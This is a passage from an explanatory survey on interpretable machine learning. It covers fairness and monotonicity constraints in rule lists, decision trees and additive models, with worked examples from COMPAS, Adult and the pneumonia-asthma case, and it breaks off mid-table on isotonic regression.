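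Accuracy also fell less than in the FairCORELS example. One unconstrained COMPAS rule set was 67.2 percent accurate, with gaps of 20 points in false negatives and 22 points in false positives. An equalized-odds limit of 0.05 lowered accuracy to 65.1 percent and the gaps to 1 and 3.4 points. The rule sets could use race as an input, which FairCORELS could not, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, equalized odds on COMPAS probably does not require losing 9 points of accuracy. Lawless and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance of FairCORELS with its public code, and they were unsure whether the cause was the code, their data preparation or their computers.

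Neither of these COMPAS rule sets ever predicts that a Black woman will reoffend, so both miss every Black woman who does. The fairness figures don't show this flaw. The constraint compared Black defendants with white ones and was not applied to women separately. Because the rule sets are short, a reader can find the flaw by checking whom the rules cover. Lawless and colleagues suggest adding constraints for each combination of race and gender.

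### Listing every good model and choosing one

Lawless and colleagues also found that two unconstrained COMPAS rule sets, learned from different splits of the data, performed almost identically but shared no rules. If many different small models are about equally accurate, some of them may already meet a constraint that the learning algorithm did not enforce. A user could then list all the good models and pick one that complies, without adding a constraint to the search or editing a finished model.

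Researchers call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set, from a phrase that the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001. If $L(h)$ is the error of model $h$ and $h^*$ is the best model of its kind, the set with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{h : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) adapts CORELS to output every rule list whose error is within a set tolerance of the best. The program discards a partial list when mistakes that later rules cannot correct already put it outside the tolerance. It also skips rules that apply to too few people and reorderings that would not change any prediction. On COMPAS, with at most two rules and a default answer allowed, the program took about 1,000 seconds to output 23,354 rule lists, of which 5,679 had an error within 9 points of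 the best.

Among the lists within 1 point of the best accuracy, the lowest parity gap between racial groups was 0.10. Within 7 points, it was 0.02. A two-rule list can therefore have near-equal rates, but not with near-best accuracy. The best list was wrong 34.8 percent of the time, and predicting "no" for everyone was wrong 44.8 percent of the time, so giving up 7 points loses most of the list's advantage over that baseline. On a slightly different version of the COMPAS data, the parity-constrained list from FairCORELS had a gap of 0.04 and an accuracy of 0.581, 10 points below the unconstrained list. Two very different methods gave similar results, which suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from the data and from the demand for a short list.

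Many of the listed models are also implausible. One that Mata and colleagues print is 60.9 percent accurate, with a parity gap of 0.052. It predicts that men with a juvenile record will reoffend, and so will anyone aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences, but that an 18-year-old with two priors and no juvenile record will not. With a full list, a person can reject such a model and look for another with a similar gap, but they may have thousands to look through.

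TreeFARMS was the first program to list the whole Rashomon set for decision trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) compares it with cruder ways of collecting good trees, such as refitting a learner to many random samples. In the same amount of time, TreeFARMS found many more distinct trees. The other methods mostly found duplicates or trees that were not good enough to belong to the set.

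The main obstacle is the number of trees. According to Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, ten yes-or-no features and a depth of four can produce more than a trillion near-best trees. Their program, SORTD, generates trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point. Each tree's score is its error plus a penalty for each leaf. Once the first test is fixed, the score is the sum of the left and right subtrees' scores, so SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side and combines them as needed. If the two best left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right ones score 0.10 and 0.32, the best tree scores 0.20 and the next best 0.42. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

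Arslan and colleagues then scored the 10 million best trees on one dataset for the gap in true positive rates and picked those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They did not use fairness in the search, whereas programs such as FairOCT build it into how the tree is learned. The same trees could be checked against any other computable requirement. But because SORTD ranks trees by accuracy and size, it will reach a compliant tree late or never if compliance lowers accuracy by several points, as parity did on COMPAS.

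A user does not always need the complete set of near-best models. In a test reported in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024), the researchers took 1,409 near-best rule sets, kept the fairest quarter and chose the best of those. Starting from a random tenth of the rule sets gave a similar result. A quarter of the models met this fairness standard by definition, but a fixed legal limit might leave far fewer. Users also have to look for fairness deliberately, as the title of *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) suggests, because an arbitrary choice among equally accurate models may not be fair.

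### Whether a compliant model of the same size exists

None of this work reports how often a near-best model of the same size meets a given constraint. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. For a given size and tolerance, it calculates the lowest and highest parity gap that any scoring system or decision diagram could have, without listing the models. A scoring system gives each feature a whole number of points and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can rejoin, and rule lists are a special case of it.

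The table gives their results for the Default data, averaged over five samples of 500 people. A negative gap means the model predicts default more often for women than for men. A tolerance of 1 percent means the model's error may be up to 1 percent of the way from the best model's error to the error from always predicting the more common outcome.

| Model and maximum size | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
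|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, 15 features | −0.160 to 0.059 | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.236 to 0.137 |
| Scoring system, 9 features | No such model | −0.098 to −0.017 | −0.176 to 0.053 |
| Decision diagram, 7 nodes | −0.279 to 0.193 | −0.280 to 0.200 | −0.330 to 0.244 |
| Decision diagram, 4 nodes | −0.272 to 0.181 | −0.273 to 0.197 | −0.312 to 0.215 |

The most accurate scoring system used 15 features and the most accurate diagram used 7 nodes. At those sizes, the range runs from clearly negative to clearly positive even at the 1 percent tolerance, so a model with nearly equal rates very probably exists. The constraint therefore need not make the best model larger on this dataset, but it can conflict with making the model smaller. With 9 features and a 5 percent tolerance, the average range lies entirely below zero, so equal rates require more features or more errors.

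The COMPAS results are less favourable. Scoring systems with five features had a parity gap of at least 0.187, even at the 20 percent tolerance. On Adult, scoring systems with fewer than 20 features always favoured men on statistical parity at that tolerance, but they could still equalise true positive rates. A fairness constraint is therefore most likely to reduce readability when the model is already about as small as it can be, and the reduction seems smaller when the definition of fairness takes the true outcome into account.

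The constraint seems to barely change the size of the decision diagrams, but their nodes are harder to read than those of an ordinary tree. Each node can weigh many features at once, so a diagram with four nodes may be as much to read as four scoring systems. The samples were also small. With 500 people, a model can reach equal rates partly by chance, and the gap between groups may reappear when the model is applied to new people.

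Robustness is closer to a safety requirement than fairness is, and near-best sets may help there too. *Falling Trees* cites 2026 work by Hsu and colleagues which found that these sets contain models that do well on fairness, robustness and privacy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with TreeFARMS that generated every small input change that would make the most accurate tree answer wrongly. Some of the other near-best trees stayed accurate on the altered inputs, and those that differed most from the attacked tree were the most robust. An operator could switch to one of them after an attack and still have a small tree to read. But the attacks targeted only the most accurate tree, and an attacker who knew about the replacement could look for its weaknesses in the same way.

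## Decision trees learned or repaired to meet a constraint

FairCORELS penalizes each rule, so a fairness limit can change both the length of its lists and their accuracy. Researchers who learn fair decision trees more often fix the tree's size in advance, so the constraint can reduce accuracy but cannot make the tree larger. Researchers working on clustering have come closer to measuring how much constraints make a tree grow, by fixing a set of constraints and testing whether any tree of a given depth can satisfy them.

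### How FairOCT finds a fair tree

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) describes FairOCT, a program that chooses all of a tree's tests together instead of one at a time.

A tree of depth $d$ has up to $2^d-1$ tests and $2^d$ leaves. FairOCT represents it with yes-or-no variables that record which feature each test uses, the answer at each leaf, and the route of each training case. Linear equations and inequalities keep the variables consistent, for instance by allowing one feature per test and sending each case left or right according to its value for that feature. FairOCT then maximises the number of training cases classified correctly. This is called mixed-integer optimisation because some of the variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers search by branch and bound, as CORELS does, and with enough time they can prove that no better tree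 of that depth exists.

A fairness limit fits into this scheme because a group's rate of positive decisions is just a sum divided by a fixed number. If $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 when the tree gives person $i$ a positive decision and 0 otherwise, and groups $a$ and $b$ have $N_a$ and $N_b$ members, statistical parity within a limit $\delta$ requires

$$\left| \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i \in a} \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i \in b} \hat{y}_i \right| \le \delta$$

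With 200 men and 100 women in the data, each approval adds 0.005 to the men's rate or 0.01 to the women's. An absolute value is not linear, so the program uses two linear inequalities instead, one for each sign. For equalized odds, it applies the limit separately to people with a positive true outcome and people with a negative one. A case-by-case safety rule would be even easier to add, since it would only fix $\hat{y}_i$ for the cases it covers.

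*Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos, 2019) presents an earlier program that penalises unfairness instead of limiting it, with one parameter setting the trade-off against accuracy. This is soft enforcement, whereas FairOCT's $\delta$ is a hard limit on the gap in the training data, though the gap can be wider among new cases.

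### Decision complexity

To compare trees with other kinds of model, Jo and colleagues propose a measure called decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a tree, they count every node, including the leaves, so a full tree of depth $d$ scores $2^{d+1}-1$. For a logistic regression, they count the inputs, and for a neural network, the connections. The ordinary trees in their comparison had no depth limit and needed only three training cases in each leaf:

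| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Full tree, depth 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Full tree, depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Neural network | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

The measure works better for comparing models of the same kind than models of different kinds. By this measure, the neural network is simpler than the ordinary tree on both COMPAS and Adult, although Jo and colleagues judge the tree easier for a person to work through. The measure also reflects the effort of reading the whole tree more than that of following one decision, because a case in a full depth-3 tree passes through only 4 of the 15 nodes.

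Decision complexity cannot show how a fairness limit affects these trees, because a full tree of depth 3 scores 15 with or without one. The drop from 779 to 15 on COMPAS comes entirely from the cap on depth.

### The accuracy cost of a small fair tree

Jo and colleagues tested FairOCT on three datasets. COMPAS had 6,172 defendants in four racial groups, and the limit applied to the largest gap between any two groups. Adult had 30,162 people, grouped by sex. German had 1,000 people with good or bad credit, and they compared those aged 25 or under with everyone older. They trained on three-quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest, using five random splits. For Adult, they used only 2,700 training cases because the solver could not handle more. They tried tree depths of 1, 2 and 3, and values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.55.

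FairOCT's decision trees were less accurate than the best of the more complex models, including random forests and neural networks, that other methods had made fairer. At the same level of disparity, the gap averaged 4.2 percentage points on new cases. On the German dataset, a random forest beat FairOCT's depth-2 trees by about 6 points, and on the COMPAS dataset, a neural network beat them by about 3.

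These averages include only the levels of disparity that both kinds of model reached. FairOCT regularly produced trees with a gap below 0.05, which the other methods rarely achieved. On COMPAS, the neural network had no results below 0.15. This difference reflects the methods more than the models, because only FairOCT let the user set a maximum gap. Someone who needs near-equal rates may still find the small tree easier to obtain.

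Accuracy varied much more on COMPAS than on Adult as the limit changed. The COMPAS trees had disparities from 0 to 0.25 and accuracies from 55 to 68 percent. The rule-list experiments of Mata and colleagues showed that a model would score about 55 percent by predicting that nobody reoffends. On Adult, accuracy varied by at most 5 points, but disparity varied by only 0.10, so the limit had less disparity to change.

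The 4.2 points are the accuracy lost by using a readable model at a given level of fairness. They don't show whether the fairness limit increases that loss, which would require comparing the accuracy gap between small and complex models with and without the limit. They also don't show whether the limit requires larger trees, because FairOCT could not exceed the depth it was given. Testing this would require fixing the accuracy and $\delta$, then looking for the smallest tree that achieved both.

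FairOCT could run such a test in principle, but it is currently too slow. Nearly every depth-3 run hit the three-hour limit before the solver could prove it had found the best tree. Trees of all three depths performed about equally well, which Jo and colleagues attribute mainly to the unfinished runs. A deeper tree might therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to a fairness limit, but these experiments cannot show how much.

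### Constraints that no shallow tree can meet

FairOCT can always return a tree, because a single leaf that gives everyone the same answer satisfies every fairness limit Jo and colleagues used. Some other constraints rule out a single leaf. In clustering, an algorithm divides cases into groups without being given the correct groups. A user who knows something about the data can add must-link constraints, which require two particular cases to be in the same group, and cannot-link constraints, which require two particular cases to be in different groups.

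Constraints like these can make a tree larger. Suppose a tree has to divide people aged 20, 30 and 40 into two groups using only age. If any division will do, one test is enough. If the 20-year-old and the 40-year-old must be together and the 30-year-old apart, the tree needs a second test, because any single cut-off that separates 20 from 30 also separates 20 from 40.

Shati, Cohen and McIlraith (2023), in *Optimal Decision Trees For Interpretable Clustering with Constraints (Extended Version)*, measured how often this happens. Their program translates the tree and the constraints into a logic formula, and a solver either finds a tree that satisfies the formula or proves that none exists. They drew random pairs of cases from datasets whose true groups were known, and used the true groups to decide whether each pair was must-link or cannot-link. The constraints were therefore always consistent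 with one another. With half as many constraints as cases, they tried 20 random sets of constraints at each depth. This is how many of the 20 the program could satisfy within 30 minutes:

| Dataset | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2 | 20 | 20 | not tested |
| Wine | 2 | 20 | 20 | not tested |
| Seeds | 0 | 14 | 20 | not tested |
| Ionosphere | 0 | 0 | 18 | not tested |
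| Glass | not tested | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| Spam | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

For Ionosphere and Glass, increasing the depth from 3 to 4 made almost all the constraint sets satisfiable, but it also raised the number of nodes in a full tree from 15 to 31. On Spam, which has 4,601 cases and 57 features, the program found no suitable tree even at depth 4. Shati and colleagues prove that a sufficiently deep tree can reproduce any grouping in which cases from different groups differ in at least one feature, so a suitable tree must exist, but it may be too large to read.

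Adding constraints at a fixed depth also made them harder to satisfy. On Ionosphere, trees of depth 3 satisfied all 20 constraint sets with one constraint for every ten cases, 11 sets with one for every four, and none with one for every two. But on two of the synthetic datasets, trees of depth 2 satisfied every set. How large a tree must be to satisfy a constraint depends on how well the constraint lines up with simple cuts on the available features.

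This is the most direct evidence in the tree literature that a constraint can require a larger model. Must-link and cannot-link constraints also resemble case-by-case safety rules more closely than parity does, because a single misplaced pair violates them. But the trees sort cases into groups instead of predicting an outcome, and the constraints are random pairs. A safety rule that covers a region defined by one or two features, such as a forbidden dose for children, should need far fewer extra tests than a hundred scattered pairs.

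Deeper trees did not always produce better groupings. Shati and colleagues scored each grouping against the true groups on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. On the Wine dataset, the average score fell from 0.82 at depth 3 to 0.71 at depth 4, even though all 20 constraint sets could be satisfied at both depths. Trees usually scored higher than groupings that met the same constraints without having to form a tree. Shati and colleagues suspect that restricting the program to small trees helps it avoid poor groupings.

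### Repairing a finished tree

The simplest way to repair a learned tree is to change the answers at some of its leaves, which can sometimes make it meet the constraint without adding a node. Jo and colleagues describe a method by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) that relabels leaves until the gap between groups is small enough. Suppose a leaf holds 22 people who repaid a loan and 18 who did not, so the tree approves everyone who reaches it. Changing the answer to "refuse" adds 4 errors on those 40 people and may bring the groups' rates closer.

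Relabelling leaves every test in place, so the tree cannot grow. It can shrink, because two leaves below the same test may end up with the same answer, which makes the test unnecessary. The tree instead loses plausibility, as the fair rule lists did, because the relabelled leaf now gives a refusal to people who mostly repay.

Kanamori and Arimura (2019), whose work Jo and colleagues also summarise, change the cut-offs in the tree. A test for income above $30,000 might become a test for income above $27,400. They choose the new cut-offs by mixed-integer optimisation so that the tree meets statistical parity or equalized odds. The tree's size in nodes and the features it tests stay the same. The tree might become less plausible if the original cut-off meant something to the reader, as a legal age or a clinical threshold does.

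The third kind of repair can add tests. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) presents FairRepair, a program that works on paths from the top of the tree to a leaf. Its fairness rule sets a minimum ratio between groups' approval rates, such as 0.8. The program first calculates the smallest number of people whose decisions would have to change. If men and women each make up half of the applicants, and the tree approves 50 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the smallest change is to approve 40 percent of women, which alters the outcome for 10 percent of applicants. Cutting the men's rate to 25 percent would also satisfy the rule but would affect 12.5 percent.

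A solver then looks for the smallest set of paths whose answers it can flip to reach the required ratio, while keeping the number of changed decisions close to that minimum. If no set works, FairRepair splits a path by adding a test and tries again. Splitting is necessary when paths cover too many applicants. In the example, if all the refused women shared one leaf, flipping it would approve every woman and change the outcome for 40 percent of applicants.

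Zhang and colleagues never needed to split a path when repairing decision trees, so the number of paths did not rise. In random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, the repair increased the average number of paths per tree by less than 5 percent. But there are two reasons to doubt that a small, readable tree would grow so little when repaired.

One reason is that the trees are large. Those learned from the Adult data had between 577 and 5,521 paths, far too many to read. Such a tree has many tiny leaves, so the solver can nearly always find some that together contain the right number of people. A depth-3 tree has at most eight leaves, so flipping any one of them may change the prediction for too many people.

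The other reason is that the published count covers only the paths that later splitting would add, and leaves out an earlier step. Before it flips anything, FairRepair divides every path by group, so that it can treat men and women on the same path differently. A path that didn't test sex before the repair may therefore need to test it afterward. With two groups, writing out the repaired tree could take up to twice as many paths, and Adult had ten groups when Zhang and colleagues combined sex and race.

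The test on sex is easy to read and makes the different treatment plain. Aghaei and colleagues call this disparate treatment, which means explicitly treating people differently when they differ only in a protected characteristic. An organisation legally forbidden to do this could not use the repaired tree, however short it was.

The repair lowered accuracy moderately. On Adult, the original trees averaged 96.3 percent accuracy. Requiring the approval rates for men and women to be within a ratio of 0.95 lowered accuracy to 90.5 percent and raised the approval rate for women from 11.3 to 29.3 percent. The same requirement for race lowered accuracy only to 94.8 percent. These accuracies are much higher than the rule lists' roughly 83 percent on Adult, probably because Zhang and colleagues repaired the trees on the same data they had used to train them.

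Jo and colleagues compared repaired trees with trees trained under the constraint, at depths 2 and 3. At the same level of disparity, FairOCT, which trains under the constraint, was 1.6 points more accurate on new cases than ordinary trees with relabelled leaves. Part of that advantage comes from FairOCT's more thorough search, which would help even without a fairness limit. Repairing a small tree instead therefore probably lowers accuracy by less than 1.6 points, with no difference in size.

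### Randomised thresholds

Flipping whole leaves hits a target rate only crudely, and splitting them makes the tree longer. Randomisation avoids both problems. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a method in 2016 that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output with a separate cut-off for each group, partly chosen at random. This method is an outside filter, in the terms used for the other cases.

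Suppose each leaf of a lending tree has a score, and the bank wants to approve 70 percent of the people in each group who would repay. In one group, a cut-off below the top leaf gives exactly 70 percent. In the other, the top leaf contains 60 percent of those who would repay and the top two leaves contain 80 percent, so no cut-off gives 70. The bank can reach 70 percent by approving everyone in the top leaf and a random half of the people in the second. A small tree is especially likely to need random approval because it has only a few distinct scores.

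The filter leaves every node of the tree unchanged and takes only a sentence or two to state, so the whole policy is still short to describe. Individual decisions are harder to explain. Two applicants from the same group with identical records can reach the same leaf and get different answers. Nothing in the tree explains the difference, and neither applicant could have changed anything to avoid it. An auditor who reruns the case may also get a different result. The bank could store the random draw to make the result repeatable, but the explanation would still be an unfavorable draw.

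A node count does not measure this. Dividing the second leaf with another test instead would give each applicant a reason, though perhaps a strange one, and would make the tree larger. In Jo and colleagues' experiments, the randomised method also failed to achieve fairness, leaving disparities of around 0.6 to 0.9. This is odd for a method designed to equalise rates, and they do not explain it.

### A theorem about simple models and equity

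In the experiments with FairOCT, some complex models were more accurate than small trees at the same disparity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove more generally, in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, that under certain assumptions every simple model has a more complex alternative that is both more accurate and more equitable.

They consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits as many as there are places. Each applicant has some features, a true value $f$ and membership of either an advantaged group $A$ or a disadvantaged group $D$. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

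- Two applicants with the same features have the same true value, whatever their group.
- Group $D$ is less well represented at every step up in value. If $\mu(x,A)$ is the share of the population that belongs to $A$ and has features $x$, then $\mu(x,A)/\mu(x,D)$ rises whenever $f(x)$ rises.
- No two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average value, apart from members of the two groups with identical features.

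A simple model divides applicants into cells. Each cell, like a leaf of a decision tree, fixes some features and ignores the rest. At least one cell contains applicants with different true values. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average value as a score. Efficiency is the average true value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them from group $D$. One model strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number.

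According to the theorem, every simple model can be strictly improved in this sense. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate it with two yes-or-no features. To add numbers to their example, suppose 1,000 people apply for a job that requires two skills. Applicants with both skills succeed, and the others would have almost no value as hires.

| Skills | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 360 | 10 |
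| First only | 90 | 40 |
| Second only | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 10 | 360 |

If an employer tests only the first skill, 500 people pass. Of these, 370 have both skills and 50 come from group $D$. If the employer fills 100 places at random from those who pass, about 74 of the people hired will succeed and 10 will come from group $D$.

Suppose the employer first hires the 10 members of group $D$ who have both skills, then fills the other 90 places at random from the remaining 490. Of the 100 hires, about 76 will now succeed and about 17 will come from group $D$. Both measures improve, but the tree grows from three nodes to seven. The original had one test and two leaves, while the new one needs tests for the first skill, the second skill and group membership.

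The general proof uses the same kind of move. If a cell contains members of both groups, one can either pull out some of its best members of $D$ and rank them higher, or pull out some of its worst members of $A$ and rank them lower. The harder case is a model in which every mixed-value cell contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that some members of $A$ must then score higher than members of $D$ with identical features, and correcting that improves both measures.

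The theorem does not imply that all added complexity helps. An employer with 370 places who tests both skills can fill every place with someone who will succeed, but only 10 of those hired, or 2.7 percent, will come from group $D$, compared with 10 percent under the one-skill test. This more complex model is more efficient but less equitable, the trade-off most people would expect. To improve both measures, a model has to use the extra information selectively.

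### Why a short model can invite discrimination

A second theorem in the same paper shows that if a model that ignores group membership is simplified at all, a decision-maker can make it more efficient by adding group membership, but this always reduces equity. In the example, 80 percent of the members of $A$ who pass the first test have both skills, compared with 20 percent of the members of $D$. An employer who cares only about success therefore has a reason to prefer group $A$ if they cannot see the second skill, but not if they can see both skills, because group membership then adds no information.

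A strict cap on size can make this worse. Suppose applicants need at least two of three credentials to qualify, and each member of $A$ has each credential with probability 0.9, while each member of $D$ has it with probability 0.1. If a tree with only one test checked a credential, 91 percent of the people who passed would be qualified. If it checked for membership in $A$ instead, 97 percent would be. The most efficient one-test tree would therefore discriminate openly by group, even though group membership has no effect on whether a person is qualified. The size cap makes a fairness constraint more necessary, and that constraint would make the tree somewhat less accurate.

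Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a possible real case in the rules that forbid employers in some parts of the United States to ask job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased after such rules took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race as a stand-in.

### How far the theorem reaches

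Kleinberg and Mullainathan identify some of the limits themselves. A lower average value for group $D$ does not guarantee that a simple model can be strictly improved. In their example, $A$ has the higher average (0.182 against 0.174), but $D$ has the higher average both among people with a certain feature and among people without it, and a simple model that uses the feature and group membership cannot be strictly improved. They also leave open whether the result holds for linear models, which would include logistic regression. Their proof covers a broader class of models, whose cells need not be defined by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. For some models in that class, every strict improvement must treat people with identical features differently, for instance by dividing them at random, so the better model would have the same problem as randomised thresholds.

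The improved models often depend on group membership, as in the job example, and the law may forbid its use. Kleinberg and Mullainathan respond that many relevant groupings, such as having grown up in a poor area, are lawful to use, and that legislators need to know what would be lost under a ban before deciding on one. Their measure of equity also differs from the constraints in the tree experiments, because it always counts more members of $D$ as better, whereas FairOCT's parity limit restricts gaps in either direction.

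A more practical objection is that the theorem gives no minimum for the improvement. The change used in the proof may affect only a tiny fraction of the applicants, and a gain that small would not justify another test. The theorem also assumes that the true value for every combination of features is known. A real learner has to estimate these values, and each added test leaves fewer cases to estimate from, which could make predictions worse on new cases.

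Later work has supported the general direction of the effect but has not settled its size. Jo and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Agarwal, which also found that more complex models can generally do strictly better on both fairness and accuracy. They present their own experiments as a measure of that trade-off, and the 4.2 points are their estimate. They also cite a 2022 paper by Semenova, Rudin and Parr on how likely a simpler model with similar accuracy is to exist, though that paper did not consider fairness.

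The theorem is about the best possible combination of equity and efficiency, but most rules require less than that. If a regulator sets a maximum gap of 0.05, a model can comply even if it could still be improved. Whether a short tree can stay within the gap at an acceptable accuracy depends on the data, and the results on Adult and COMPAS were quite different.

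## Risk curves forced to rise or fall

A monotone constraint restricts the direction of one input's effect, whereas fairness limits restrict how a model treats groups on average. For example, a monotone constraint can require that predicted risk never fall as a patient gets older. A case involving pneumonia made such corrections well known. In the mid-1990s, a project on the cost of health care tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One rule-learning method produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

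Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain the rule in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

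The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not see what else might need correcting. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

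### What the additive model exposed

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the project's data on 14,199 patients. They trained an additive model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has 46 curves, one for each input, and 10 heat maps for pairs of inputs. It looks up the patient's value on each graph and adds the results to a baseline to get a score $s$, which it converts to a probability of death:

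$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 percent, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient who died above a random one who survived, was 0.858. Logistic regression reached 0.843 and a random forest 0.846, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here.

The asthma graph showed lower risk for patients with asthma than for those without. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, perhaps because these patients too got care earlier or more aggressively. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 AAAS talk, the 1990s team missed the chest-pain effect because the rule learner produced no rule about it.

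An editor can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change their average score. Neither edit lengthens the model, whereas each correction to the thyroid rule base added a rule.

Whether the graph needs editing depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. A hospital deciding who gets that care needs the edited version.

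### Editing curves by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models on screen. A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it rise or fall throughout, or set it to zero. After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy and shows which kinds of patient the edit affects. It also keeps a log where users can record their reasons.

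A machine-learning researcher edited the pneumonia model in discussion with a physician and two other researchers. They removed the effect of asthma, giving asthmatics an average risk score for that feature. They called this conservative, since asthmatics might deserve a higher score. The model's predicted risk also dropped above age 100, to the level of patients about 30 years younger. The data included few patients that old, and the physicians did not want to deny them care on such weak evidence, so the team raised the end of the age curve to match slightly younger patients. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Among the 28 patients affected, the model now wrongly classed two more as high risk.

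Another model predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. A physician on the team trained it on four-fifths of a hospital's 26,564 patient records and then edited it with GAM Changer. Its curve for breathing rate fluctuated where risk should only have risen. A straight line would have fixed this but erased a plateau at moderately fast breathing. Such breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need sepsis treatment. The physician made the smallest change that kept the curve from falling, which preserved the plateau. The physician also kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressure. Those readings were mostly errors, but the physician considered a false alarm safer than a missed case.

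### What a monotone constraint requires

Let $f(x_j, x_{-j})$ be the model's score, where $x_j$ is the constrained input and $x_{-j}$ stands for all the others. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, define an increasing constraint as

$$f(a, x_{-j}) \le f(b, x_{-j}) \quad \text{whenever } a \le b, \text{ for every } x_{-j}$$

A decreasing constraint reverses the first inequality. If each input has only its own curve, the other curves contribute the same amount to both sides and cancel, so an increasing constraint requires only that the curve for $x_j$ never falls. For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, this means the score for "yes" must be at least the score for "no".

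The definition compares two cases that differ in only one input. Real patients who differ in one respect usually differ in others too, which causes the main difficulty with constraints in training.

### Limiting the trees during boosting

Boosting builds a model from many small trees, each fitted to the earlier trees' remaining errors. If every tree tests only one input, the trees that test age add up to a stepped curve for age. To keep that curve from falling, the algorithm rejects any split on age that would give the older side a lower value than the younger side.

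That check alone is not enough, because later splits can undo it. Suppose a split gives younger patients 0.3 and older patients 0.6. A further split among the younger patients could create a leaf with a value of 0.7, above the older patients' 0.6. LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, prevented this by setting a limit halfway between the two sides' original values, which is 0.45 here. Later leaves had to stay at or below that limit on the younger side and at or above it on the older side.

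*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows that the halfway limit is stricter than necessary. In its example, the first split again gives values of 0.3 and 0.6, and another split divides the higher side into leaves worth 0.5 and 0.8. A group on the lower side has a true value of 0.7, but LightGBM could give it at most 0.45. The paper's faster method uses the smallest value on the higher side as the limit, so the group gets 0.5. The slower method compares only leaves that the constraint relates, here the group and the leaf worth 0.8, so the group gets its correct value of 0.7. Part of the accuracy lost under a constraint can therefore come from how the program enforces it.

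If every tree obeys the constraint, the whole model does too, because when no tree's output falls as an input grows, the sum of the outputs cannot fall either. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which describes a program for predicting how well substances dissolve, includes this proof.

### Correcting a finished curve

The other option is to train without the constraint and then replace the curve with the closest one that never falls. This is isotonic regression. If the original curve has values $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and $w_i$ training cases fall at step $i$, it finds new values $g_i$ that minimise

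$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (g_i - y_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to } g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_n$$

The standard method is to pool adjacent violators. Whenever a step is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of cases. It then checks the pooled step against its neighbours and repeats until nothing falls. Here is an invented age curve with five steps:

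| Age | Patients | Original score | First pooling | Second pooling | Third pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 500 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 60–69 | 400 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.32** |
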